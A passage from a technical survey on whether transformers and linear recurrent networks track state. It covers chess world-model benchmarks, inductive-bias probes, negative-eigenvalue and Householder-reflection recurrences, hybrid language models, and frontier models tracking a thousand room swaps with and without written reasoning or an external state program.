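Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, varied the kind and the number of games separately. They trained 24 chess transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on six sets of games in source-target notation, using four training objectives. They call a network *sound* if the move it chooses is legal after every legal history. A single counterexample disproves soundness, and the test doesn't need a probability threshold, which they criticise as arbitrary.

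Various opponents played White against each network to find counterexamples, which were games in which the network made an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was sound. One opponent always chose the legal move that made the network's most probable illegal reply as likely as possible, and it forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games.

Training on more games made networks of the same depth less likely to make an illegal move during a game. Against an opponent that moved at random, a network trained in the usual way on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 95.4% of games. The rate fell to 85.4% with 2 million training games and 67.3% with 10 million.

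The networks trained on played games did better against the same opponent, making illegal moves in 82.3% of games after training on 500,000 high-quality games and in 10.7% after training on 16 million human games from the internet. These rates are per game, so they depend on how long games last. A network that plays well may checkmate a random opponent quickly, while one that has learned to play at random must keep finding legal moves for much longer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that human games teach the rules better, although it seems to contradict the Othello result. Still, the results show that training on human play need not make a network fail badly when its opponent plays strangely.

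Balogh and Jelasity also tested the networks against an opponent that played White and picked the legal move that made a board probe's error largest. If the networks relied on the board that the probe reads, these moves should have caused many illegal replies. In all 12 networks trained on random games, they caused fewer illegal replies than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their networks.

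However, their probes read the last layer, and editing the board there had no effect in Hazineh and colleagues' Othello network either. That network used a board representation in earlier layers, and the chess networks may do the same.

### Carrying the state over to a new task

The work by Vafa and other researchers in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests how a trained network learns something new. A network that organises histories by state should also generalise by state. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and continue the network's training on 100 labelled histories. They then record its predictions for other histories and repeat the process with 100 such sets of labels. This *inductive bias probe* produces two scores:

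R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

The researchers rescaled R and D so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. They tested five architectures on the five-square walker from the example above, with a third token that leaves the walker in place. All the networks predicted legal steps 100% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on R and 0.68 on D, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

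On Othello the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures, and no recurrent architecture did well on both. A transformer with random initial weights, trained only on the labels, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict Othello moves therefore gave the network no advantage in generalising by board.

The networks seemed instead to group together states with the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained Mamba networks to output the board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. This makes sense because next-move training rewards a network only for its move predictions. In the walker's world, squares 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next tokens, so a network can predict which tokens are allowed next without distinguishing those squares.

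The best-known result of the paper is about planets. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. With 1% of the true forces in our solar system as training data, its other force predictions were poor.

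To find out what law the network was following, the researchers trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none was Newton's law. When the researchers gave another predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

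One can object that predicting orbits doesn't require forces. The simulation leaves out the attraction between planets, so each planet follows a fixed ellipse, and a network can continue the ellipse without representing the force that produces it. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. The paper partly answers this objection. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled the forces separately for each planet to remove the effect of its mass, and the network's force predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again returned a meaningless formula.

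Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls this kind of competence "fractured understanding", in which the system's predictions reflect real regularities but the system relies on many locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles. That describes the orbit network well. But a poor inductive-bias score does not prove that a network lacks a faithful model. A network could compute the exact board in its middle layers and use it for every move, yet rely on other features of the history when it learns a new task.

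### Chess-World-Model

A network trained to predict moves may fail to represent the board because its training didn't require it to. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) removes that possibility by training networks on the board directly. The network reads a game in source-target notation and outputs the full position after every move. During training, it receives the correct position each time. The benchmark therefore measures what an architecture can learn under full supervision, rather than whether a representation of the board emerges from predicting moves.

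Of the 75 labels for each position, 64 are for the squares, one is for the side to move, four record castling rights, two record a possible en passant capture, and four encode the move number and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. A position counts as exactly right only if all 75 are correct.

Walker and Lyons used 10 million human games for training and validation. They compared a transformer with three linear recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, whose transition matrices are more expressive than the original Mamba's. Each architecture had versions with one, two, four and six layers, ranging from about 3 million to 43 million parameters.

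Walker and Lyons tested the networks on 10,000 new human games and 10,000 games of random legal play. Random play follows the same rules but soon leads to positions unlike those in human games, so common patterns are less useful to the networks. Every move in the random games, as a pair of squares, also occurs in the training data, so unfamiliar move tokens cannot explain any errors. The random games are also much longer, averaging 328 moves compared with 69 in the human games, counting both players' moves. They therefore made a third test set by cutting the random games to the lengths of the human ones.

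These are the percentages of positions that the largest networks got exactly right:

| Architecture | Human games | Random games, equal length | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 |

At this size, the architectures score almost the same on human games. Memorisation does not explain the high scores, because accuracy stayed between 99.93% and 99.98% when the researchers excluded positions whose move sequences also occurred in training. Error rates were dozens of times higher on random games of equal length. The networks tracked 74% to 89% of the random games correctly from start to finish, compared with about 99% or more of the human games.

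The transformer and the recurrent networks differed more when they were smaller. With one layer, the transformer got 26.7% of positions from human games exactly right, while the recurrent networks got between 41% and 52%. With two layers, the transformer reached 74.4% and the recurrent networks between 96.6% and 99.1%. On random games of equal length, the two-layer transformer got 39.1% right and Gated DeltaNet got 88.4%.

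Gated DeltaNet's low figure on full-length random games is partly due to the counters. It got the whole board right in 87.4% of positions but both counters right in only 65.9%. Its exact accuracy was still 86.8% after 160 to 180 moves by either player, then fell to 13.2% after 240 to 260. Few human games last that long, so the training data probably included few such high move numbers. By 500 moves, none of the four largest networks got any position exactly right, although more than 93% of their individual labels were still correct.

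Walker and Lyons also compared each recurrent network with a version whose transition matrices were less expressive. On random games of equal length, SLiCE beat its simpler version by 5.34 to 22.18 percentage points, depending on size, and Mamba-3 beat Mamba-2 by 3.23 to 13.20 points. One version of Gated DeltaNet allowed only positive eigenvalues in its transition matrices, and the other also allowed negative ones, which can flip the sign of part of the hidden vector. Allowing negative eigenvalues raised accuracy by 1.15, 8.05 and 2.00 points with one, two and four layers, but lowered it by 0.15 points with six.

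A lack of expressive power probably does not explain this reversal, because the two versions have the same number of parameters and the one with negative eigenvalues can do essentially everything the other can. The statistical interval around the difference excludes zero, but it accounts only for variation between test games, so another training run might have given a different result.

The SLiCE and Mamba comparisons are harder to interpret because the simpler versions have different numbers of parameters from the full networks. Size does not explain the whole difference for SLiCE, since a network with 18.6 million parameters scored 94.4%, while its simpler version scored 91.3% with 27.2 million.

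Walker and Lyons caution that random play is only one way to depart from human games, and that hostile opponents or positions chosen to test castling might expose other weaknesses. The results also depend on the input format and training method that all the networks shared. Chess has no noise, chance events or hidden pieces, and Walker and Lyons warn against treating a high score as evidence that a network can model the world in general.

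### Depth, data and optimisation

A network can lose track of the state for at least three reasons. It may have too few layers to compute the state. A narrower rule may have fit its training data as well as the general rule. Or optimisation, the process that adjusts the weights, may have missed a solution that the network could express and that would have fit the training data better. Any of these can produce the same illegal move, so researchers have to change one factor at a time to find the cause.

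The direct test for a depth limit is to add layers while keeping the width and the training data fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal did this with A5 sequences and found that extra layers helped far more than extra width, as a depth limit would predict. Chess-World-Model does not separate the two effects, because its larger networks are both deeper and wider.

Sometimes a known solution rules depth out. In the five-square experiment, the walker never tries to step past an end, so its square is always

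1 + (number of R steps) − (number of L steps).

One attention layer can gather these counts, and the transformer had 12 layers. Its weak inductive-bias scores must have another cause.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression precision was only 0.21. The models could reason in writing before they answered, so fixed depth does not obviously explain that failure either.

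**Training data.** Researchers can test whether the training data is the cause by training the same architecture on different histories. The two Othello copies both had eight layers, so eight are enough to produce the random-game copy's results. The Manhattan networks trained on traffic routes and on random walks both had 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, but the traffic-route network had a compression score of 0.05 and the random-walk network 0.50. These differences suggest that the data is the cause, although in both cases the better network was also trained on more examples.

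Training networks on equal numbers of human and random games would separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. Balogh and Jelasity have 500,000 chess games of each kind, but they test the networks in games against opponents, which end at different points for different networks. Testing every network on the same fixed move histories and counting errors per position would avoid this problem.

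The useful experiment for Chess-World-Model would be to train the six-layer transformer on random games and test it again on new random games of the same length. If its accuracy rose to nearly the 99.96% it reached on human games, the earlier gap would have come from the training data. If the gap remained, random games might require more computation than human games of the same length, perhaps because they contain longer chains of moves that depend on one another.

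The best evidence of an optimisation problem comes from Shakerinava and colleagues' AUSSM, which learned S3 only when they started it near a hand-written solution. The difficulty therefore lay in the training rather than the architecture.

When no solution is known, researchers can repeat the training from different random weights. If one run succeeds and another fails with the same architecture and data, neither depth nor data alone can explain the failure. Walker and Lyons tried 1,728 combinations of architecture, size and training settings, so badly chosen settings are a less likely explanation for their results. But they used the same random seed for all of them, so the search doesn't show how much the results vary with the seed.

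## Does adding recurrence let a network track state for longer?

A recurrent layer passes its hidden vector along the sequence, so it does not need an extra layer for each update. How long it can track state depends on which transformations its transition matrices can apply to that vector. S4 and Mamba have this kind of recurrence but stay within TC0, because the matrices in each of their layers commute.

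### What an update has to do

To track five cups, a transition matrix has to vary with the input, move contents between entries, and preserve the differences between states. If each update shrinks these differences even slightly, rounding eventually makes the states indistinguishable.

Eigenvalues show which matrices can do this. When a matrix only rescales a vector, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The matrix that swaps two entries leaves (1, 1) unchanged and turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Many linear recurrent networks allow only eigenvalues between 0 and 1, which excludes the swap.

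The same restriction prevents a network from tracking a light switch. Suppose a layer has a single entry h and replaces it with ah + b at each flip, where a is between 0 and 1. With a = ½ and b = 1, h goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, and its rounded value eventually stops changing. With a = 1, h counts the flips, but the count takes more and more bits to store, and the network also has to learn which counts are odd.

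A negative factor solves the problem. In an example from Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, the entry starts at 0 and follows the rule

h_t = −h_{t−1} + 1 for a flip,
h_t = h_{t−1} otherwise.

Each flip turns 0 into 1 or 1 into 0. The inputs 0, 0, 1, 1 give the states 0, 0, 1, 0, and the entry always fits in one bit.

Grazzi and colleagues also proved that extra layers can't replace the negative factor. At finite precision, a linear recurrent network of fixed depth can track the light switch at every length only if at least one of its transition matrices has a negative or complex eigenvalue. Sarrof and colleagues had proved this for diagonal matrices, and the new theorem extends the result to non-diagonal ones.

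The fix replaces each diagonal entry s of Mamba's matrix, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. This takes no extra computation, and the hidden vector stays stable because no factor exceeds 1 in absolute value. The researchers trained networks on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256 bits. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the change raised Mamba's best score in three runs from 0.000 to 1.000. A transformer scored 0.022.

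Counting modulo 3 is harder because repeatedly multiplying an entry by a real number can make it alternate between two values but not cycle through three. Grazzi and colleagues prove that real diagonal matrices cannot count modulo 3 at finite precision, even with negative entries and several layers. Cycling through three values requires something like a rotation by 120 degrees, which has complex eigenvalues.

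### Building permutations from reflections

DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, has a transition matrix that is not diagonal:

A = I − β k kᵀ.

I is the identity matrix, and the network computes the number β and the length-1 vector k from the current token. The matrix subtracts β times the part of the hidden vector that lies along k. With β = 0 nothing changes, with β = 1 that part disappears, and with β = 2 it reverses, making the matrix a *Householder reflection*. The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1 and works as a memory that erases the old value stored under the key k and writes a new one. Doubling the range, so that β can go up to 2, makes reflections possible.

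*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill et al.) illustrates the difference with k = (1, −1)/√2. If the ball is under the first of two cups, the hidden vector is (1, 0). With β = 1, the matrix averages the two entries, giving (½, ½), and the ball's position is lost. With β = 2, it swaps them, giving (0, 1).

One reflection can perform any single swap. Moving three cups around a cycle takes two swaps: exchanging the first two cups of ABC gives BAC, and exchanging the last two then gives BCA. A five-way cycle takes four. Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, therefore apply several DeltaNet updates for each token, so that the transition matrix becomes a product:

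A = (I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ)(I − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ) ⋯ (I − β_m k_m k_mᵀ).

Grazzi and colleagues proved that one layer that multiplies m factors together can track any permutation group in which each update moves at most m + 1 objects. S5 therefore needs at most four factors. No factor can lengthen the hidden vector, so their product can't either. Subtracting all the terms from the identity matrix at once would give a matrix that could lengthen the vector. That matrix would also always be symmetric, so it could swap two objects but couldn't cycle three.

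Siems and colleagues trained one-layer networks on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of up to 512. As the theorem predicts, the networks needed two factors to track S3 and four to track S5. With β restricted to its original range, they failed even at the training length, however many factors they had.

S4 and A5 needed only two factors, fewer than the three and four that the theorem suggests, because both can be represented as groups of rotations in three-dimensional space, and two reflections make any such rotation. S4 is the group of rotations of a cube, and A5 is the group of rotations of a dodecahedron. A network can represent the 60 states of A5 as 60 positions of a point in space, using three numbers, even though the A5 word problem is NC1-complete. The rotations for A5 involve irrational numbers, whereas swap matrices contain only zeros and ones, so rounding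 errors could build up on very long sequences. In a network trained on S4, Siems and colleagues found a head that used two reflections for every permutation. Three directions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the head's keys.

Adding layers helped less than adding factors. Two DeltaNet layers with one factor each can track S3 in theory, but they did poorly in training, and tracking S3 took three layers. Five layers were not enough for S4 or S5.

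The input format can provide the extra factors. Grazzi and colleagues' five-layer DeltaNet failed on S5 at sequence lengths below 30, even though it had trained on length 32. When they wrote each permutation as four tokens, the same design stayed accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. One layer was enough when every permutation was a single swap or the identity.

### Expressive power and the cost of training

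Linear recurrent networks can train in parallel because their updates combine. Applying h → A₁h + b₁ and then h → A₂h + b₂ gives

h → A₂A₁h + (A₂b₁ + b₂),

which has the same form as a single update. An associative scan can therefore compute all the hidden vectors in about log2 n rounds. The cost of a round depends on the matrices. Products of diagonal matrices stay diagonal and take one multiplication per entry. Dense matrices can express much more, but multiplying two dense 128×128 matrices takes about two million multiplications.

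SLiCE, the family of networks in *Structured Linear CDEs* (2025), includes a version with block-diagonal matrices, which have small dense blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A block with five rows can represent any rearrangement of five cups. With 16 blocks of eight rows, multiplying two 128×128 matrices takes about 8,000 multiplications. *Universal Time Series Generation with Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) points out that the product is also block-diagonal, so matrix products need no more multiplications in later rounds of the scan. *Structured Linear CDEs* proves that, with a large enough hidden vector, these networks can approximate any function of an input sequence that dense ones can. On six time-series datasets, replacing a nonlinear update with a block-diagonal linear one made training steps 20 times faster on average, with no loss of average accuracy.

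RWKV-7, like DeltaNet, uses a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one matrix, which is the product of a column and a row. Merrill and colleagues report that both can solve PNC1-complete problems, where PNC1 is a class that contains NC1. Products of such matrices lose this form, because each multiplication can raise the rank of the added matrix by one. DeltaNet's implementations avoid most of the extra computation by processing the sequence in chunks.

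Mamba-3 rotates pairs of entries in its state by angles that depend on the input. This is equivalent to multiplying the state by a diagonal matrix of complex numbers, so the theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues about such matrices should apply. If it does, Mamba-3 can count modulo 3 and, with enough layers, could track three cups, but no number of layers would let it track five cups at every sequence length.

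*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) returns to a nonlinear update. Two nonlinear steps do not generally combine into one step of the same form, so the layer can't use a scan and has to process tokens in order. Other researchers have recovered some parallelism by guessing all the hidden states and correcting them repeatedly with Newton's method. Mishra and colleagues consider this impractical at scale because it takes a lot of memory and an unpredictable number of corrections. Diagonal matrices make the method practical but give up much of the expressive power.

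Older nonlinear networks such as LSTMs also did worse than linear ones at language modelling. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the older networks' small hidden states, and give M²RNN a matrix as its hidden state instead of a vector. They report that M²RNN tracks S3 perfectly on sequences longer than those in training.

| Network | Update | Can it track five cups at every length? | Training |
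|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | Diagonal, complex | No, if the theorem for diagonal models applies | Parallel, cheap products |
| RWKV-7 | Diagonal plus rank one | Yes, with enough layers | Parallel |
| DeltaProduct | Product of reflections | Yes, in one layer with four factors | Parallel, with cost proportional to the number of factors |
| Block-diagonal SLiCE | Small dense blocks | Yes, in one layer | Parallel, cost grows with block size |
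| M²RNN | Nonlinear | Yes | One token after another |

A network may need only a few of these slow layers. Mishra and colleagues replaced a single recurrent layer with M²RNN in networks that already combined attention and recurrence. They report that this improved accuracy about as much as replacing all the recurrent layers, with little effect on training speed.

### Do the gains survive in language models?

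Most of these results come from networks trained only to track state. Language models have to do many other things, and their training text seldom contains long sequences of permutations.

Negative eigenvalues alone had little effect on Grazzi and colleagues' language models. Average benchmark scores fell by 0.3 points for a DeltaNet with 340 million parameters and rose by 0.9 for a Mamba of similar size, though the DeltaNet got better at predicting code and mathematics. DeltaProduct's extra factors improved language modelling slightly and helped more on texts longer than those in training, but Siems and colleagues suspect that the gain on longer texts came from better forgetting. A DeltaNet head with 128 dimensions needs 128 tokens to clear its memory completely, while a DeltaProduct head of the same size with three factors per token needs about 43.

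In *Olmo Hybrid*, a much larger test, Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo 3, a transformer with seven billion parameters, with a hybrid of about the same size. They replaced attention over a limited window in three quarters of the layers with Gated DeltaNet (DeltaNet with an added decay factor) and allowed negative eigenvalues. The remaining layers kept full attention.

Hybrid networks keep some attention layers because recurrent layers are bad at looking things up. A hidden state of fixed size cannot store an arbitrarily long list, but attention can look back at the original tokens. In one synthetic task, a program lists some bits, sets five variables to positions in the list, and swaps the variables' values many times. The network must then output the bit at the position held by one of the variables. A hybrid can track the swaps in a recurrent layer and look up the bit with attention.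 Merrill and colleagues prove that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve this task at every input length if TC0 and NC1 differ, and that a purely recurrent network can't either, because its memory is too small.

Their trained networks followed this pattern. Transformers and purely recurrent networks got worse as the task grew, while the hybrid stayed almost perfect. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% with 128 swaps, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing a bit at random. Removing them made no difference on simple lookups.

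The hybrid language model, trained on about six trillion tokens, was more efficient than Olmo 3. It reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a benchmark with inputs of about 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both models used the same method for extending their context.

These gains are weaker evidence that language models benefit from state tracking. Running code is the clearest everyday use for it, but the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on coding after the main stage of training (17.1 compared with 19.6). After a second stage on selected data, it was slightly ahead (32.9 compared with 32.1), and the two were almost equal on a separate coding test. The models also differ in more than their ability to track state, since a recurrent layer can carry information from beyond the attention window it replaces.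 Merrill and colleagues argue that a more expressive network can learn more of the many small tasks implicit in ordinary text, and therefore needs less data. The results are compatible with this explanation, but also with others.

### Learning to track state from code

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* uses a setup closer to ordinary language-model training. Siems and colleagues trained networks to predict the next token in Python sessions where commands rearrange five variables and print statements sometimes show the value of one. They compared a transformer, a DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues and a DeltaNet without them, each with 280 million parameters. The training sessions had up to 64 commands, with at most eight between print statements.

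On sessions with 128 commands and 16 commands between print statements, only the DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs. A fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which is a pretrained transformer, lost accuracy quickly as print statements became rarer, even though its sessions had only 64 commands.

They then looked for the mechanism in DeltaNet. A single head, in layer 12, consistently set β to about 2, as a reflection requires. When they gradually reduced the range of β in that head until negative eigenvalues were impossible, accuracy fell sharply. Doing the same to any other head in the layer had no effect. The network thus relied on the reflections the theory requires. Each reflection can make only one swap, but a command spans several tokens, so the network probably spreads a larger rearrangement over those tokens.

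In these sessions, the input showed every change. Real programs also contain lines whose outcome is hidden, such as "if a random number is below 0.5, swap a and b". After such a line, the best a network can do is maintain a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible arrangement. Siems and colleagues show that linear recurrence has trouble in this case.

Suppose a world has three states and the current belief is (0, ½, ½). An update moves half the probability of each of states 2 and 3 to state 1, giving (½, ¼, ¼). Then a print statement rules out state 1. Setting its entry to 0 leaves (0, ¼, ¼), which adds up to ½, so an exact calculation divides by ½ and gets back to (0, ½, ½).

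A linear layer can delete the entry, but it cannot perform the division, because the divisor depends on the hidden vector itself. It could leave the division to the output step, since the proportions are still right. But if the same two events keep recurring, the stored numbers halve each time:

½, ¼, ⅛, 1⁄16, …

Eventually they round to zero and the belief is gone. A nonlinear recurrent network could rescale its belief after every observation.

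A more compact code stores the probability of each object being in each position, and print statements can restore some of the lost numbers. This works if the program prints all the variables from time to time, but fails if it keeps printing one variable while the network has to infer another by elimination. Siems and colleagues analysed only these two codes and report no results comparing trained linear and nonlinear networks on such programs. Their argument identifies a likely weakness of linear recurrence but doesn't prove that every linear network must have it. The problem does not arise when every change is visible or the program regularly reveals its full state.

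### Loops through layers and loops through time

Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that where a network stores its state matters, as well as how powerful the update is. When a transformer computes each state from the previous one, each new state appears at least one layer higher than the last, where the layers below can't access it.

Looping a block of layers adds depth, but Mozer and colleagues argue that it does not let a network track state indefinitely. All positions go through the first pass together, then all go through the second. If the state at position 10 is ready after the third pass, position 11 cannot use it until at least the fourth. Each further update therefore needs a later pass, and the network can no longer update the state after the last one.

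Recurrent designs can be classified by whether information loops through the layers, along the sequence or both, and by how many tokens the network reads per recurrent step. Looped transformers loop only through the layers and process many tokens per step. DeltaNet, Mamba and RWKV-7 pass information along the sequence one token at a time, and DeltaProduct takes several steps per token. A feedback transformer combines both kinds of recurrence, because its lower layers can read what the upper layers computed at earlier positions. Recurrence alone is not sufficient for state tracking, since Mamba is recurrent but cannot track whether a light switch is on or off after a series of flips.

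The log-depth constructions weaken the argument against looping. A scan can compute the state at position 11 without first computing the state at position 10, so it doesn't need another layer for each update. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer needs only 20 passes through its repeated block for a million updates. A fixed number of passes still limits the sequence length, but that limit can grow exponentially with the number of passes. Mozer and colleagues accept the construction but object that it does not show that networks can learn such solutions. In ordinary transformers trained on A5, the required depth did grow logarithmically with sequence length, though only up to about 300 elements.

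Mozer and colleagues also claim that tracking a state indefinitely under an arbitrary update rule requires computation that cannot run in parallel across the sequence during training. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, which they list as a promising direction, trains in parallel and can follow swaps at any length. This is compatible with their claim if "arbitrary" is read literally, because swaps are a special case. The combined effect of a thousand cup swaps still fits in one small matrix, so a scan can compute it.

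Linear updates suit chess better than Othello. An ordinary chess move in source-target notation can be written as swapping the contents of two squares and then clearing the source square, whatever pieces stand on them. A linear layer can do this with one reflection and one erasure, which may help explain why linear recurrent networks did well on Chess-World-Model. In Othello, the discs that a move turns over depend on the board, so no comparably small matrix describes the move. A recurrent network that applied the rules of Othello move by move would probably need a nonlinear update.

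Linear recurrence also leaves part of the problem that Mozer and colleagues raise unsolved. It keeps the state in the layer that computes it, rather than moving it up through the network, but only the layers above can use it. In their example of Fred at the river bank, the lower layers would still process the next mention of "bank" without information about which kind was meant. Feeding the upper layers' results back to the bottom would solve this, but then the network could not start processing a token until it had finished the previous one.

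That slows training. A scan over 4,096 tokens takes 12 rounds, while a network with full feedback has to make 4,096 passes in order, leaving much of the hardware idle. Feedback slows text generation less, because a language model already generates one token at a time. Some of the conflict between expressive power and parallel training is unavoidable if the complexity classes P and NC differ, as most theorists suspect. In that case, Merrill and colleagues note, a network able to express every problem solvable in polynomial time could not process long sequences efficiently in parallel.

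Mozer and colleagues suggest two compromises. Developers could train a model in parallel first and add feedback only in a later, shorter stage, or they could update the state once per sentence instead of once per token.

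## Do large language models lose track of state, and does writing it down help?

A language model can send a result from its top layer back to its bottom layer by writing the result as text and then reading it. Results on state-tracking tests therefore depend heavily on whether the model may write anything before it answers. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave Qwen3.8-27B two successive rearrangements of five items and asked for the resulting arrangement. The model solved 3 of 100 such problems without visible reasoning and 96 when it wrote out intermediate steps.

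When the model failed, it usually gave the latest rearrangement as its answer, as if the earlier one hadn't happened. A model with 0.8 billion parameters, also without visible reasoning, could read one rearrangement but not combine two. It was right in 296 of 299 cases with one rearrangement and 2 of 299 with two.

These pretrained models had presumably never learned to combine two rearrangements in a single pass, at least in this notation. The depth limit does not explain the result, because combining two rearrangements takes one round of a scan, and the 12-layer models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained on permutations learned to combine about 100.

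### Writing the arrangement after every swap

The limit on fixed-depth networks applies to a single pass through the layers, and a model that writes 100 tokens makes 100 passes.

Take five cups, A to E, and the eight swaps from the earlier scan example. The model writes the arrangement after each swap:

| Swap | Positions exchanged | Arrangement written |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | ABCDE |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | CBADE |
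| 2 | 3 and 5 | CBEDA |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | CDEBA |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | DCEBA |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | DCEAB |
| 6 | 1 and 4 | ACEDB |
| 7 | 2 and 3 | AECDB |
| 8 | 1 and 3 | CEADB |

If the ball starts under cup A, it ends in position 3, as in the scan. To write the arrangement after swap 6, the network only has to find "DCEAB" and the sixth swap, then exchange two letters. Attention can fetch both, and there are only 120 × 10 = 1,200 possible combinations of arrangement and swap, so a fixed number of layers is enough. The thousandth swap needs no more layers than the sixth, as long as the network can still find its place in the list.

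The same method works for any world with finitely many states, because a finite table can specify how its state changes. According to Lee's summary of a 2024 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer can recognise every regular language, and so solve the S5 word problem, if it can write out a number of intermediate steps proportional to the input's length.

If every letter is a token and a separator follows each arrangement, the eight swaps take 48 tokens and a thousand swaps take 6,000. The model has to write these tokens in order, so a 32-layer model goes through 192,000 layers in sequence to write 6,000 tokens, while Merrill and Sabharwal's scan construction would process a thousand swaps in 45 layers. Mistakes are also more persistent, since a wrong letter after swap 5 will be wrong in later arrangements unless the model corrects it.

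The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but a trained model may still make mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 230 to 250 tokens per rearrangement, far more than the arrangement itself requires, and never ran out of space. It solved all the problems with 8, 16 or 32 rearrangements. It gave every intermediate state correctly in 23 of 25 problems with 64 rearrangements, 6 of 8 with 128, and 1 of 4 with 256.

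### A thousand room swaps

For a longer test, Lee wrote documents in which five people start in five rooms and pairs of them swap rooms, one pair per line. The model had to say where everyone ended up. Ten models attempted five documents with 1,000 swaps each. They could reason in writing but were told not to run code or use tools.

| Model | Documents solved, out of five |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
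| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 carbon-high | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 xhigh | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |

In one of the five documents, everyone ended up back where they started. Answering "nobody moved" every time would solve that document and place 1.4 of the five people correctly on average. Terra, Luna and Qwen averaged 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, all below that. Nemotron reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every document without giving an answer, so its score does not show how well it would have done with a higher limit.

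Two of the successful models used these median numbers of reasoning tokens:

| Model | 100 swaps | 300 swaps | 1,000 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3,092 | 9,037 | 27,661 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,389 | 8,169 | 15,534 |

Sonnet wrote about 30 tokens per swap at every length, as expected if it updated the state step by step. Sol went from 24 tokens per swap to 16 on long documents, perhaps because it used a shorter notation. At 1,000 swaps, Sonnet took a median of 136 seconds and cost about $0.33 per document.

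Five documents per length are too few to rank a model that scores five above one that scores four. Lee is the only author, and he works for Attractor Dynamics, a company that has withheld the trained parts of the system he proposes as an alternative.

### Keeping the state outside the model

That system, the *exact-state layer*, uses the language model only to read the changes. An ordinary program keeps the state as an integer and combines the changes with a 120 × 120 multiplication table. Lee tested seven models this way, giving them 50 lines at a time and asking only which pair swapped on each line. All seven solved every document at all three lengths, including the four that had solved none of the longest documents by reasoning. Sonnet's median time for 1,000 swaps fell from 136 to 10 seconds, and its cost fell by 55%.

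So these models could read the swaps, and failed only when they also had to combine a thousand of them. But the program tracks the state, so the system's success does not show that the network can. The task also did not need a language model. A regular expression, which matches fixed text patterns, solved all 15 documents when combined with the same kind of program, in a fraction of a millisecond each.

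Lee also read events directly from a model's activations, without having the model write anything. He trained a small classifier on the activations of the 0.8-billion-parameter model that had failed to combine two rearrangements, leaving the model unchanged. The classifier read all 43,687 events correctly in each of 299 test sequences. In a repeat on another machine, it made no errors in 298 of the 299 sequences. In the remaining one, it misread event 278, and the state was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end.

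To limit such damage, the program can apply several candidate changes when the classifier's two highest scores are close. It then keeps a set of possible states, like a belief state without the probabilities. When Lee replayed 24 misreadings this way, the set always contained the true state. But this method left the program unable to give a definite answer at 74% to 99.7% of positions in long sequences. A 25th misreading had such a wide gap between the two scores that the program treated it as certain.

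The layer helps less when the changes are hard to read. On free-form comments from software issue trackers, a specially trained reader identified a field's new value in 68.8% of cases, while guessing based on how common each value was succeeded in 61.0%. On questions about long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 94.7% alone and 86.0% with the external program.

### Constants, overwriting, addition and swaps

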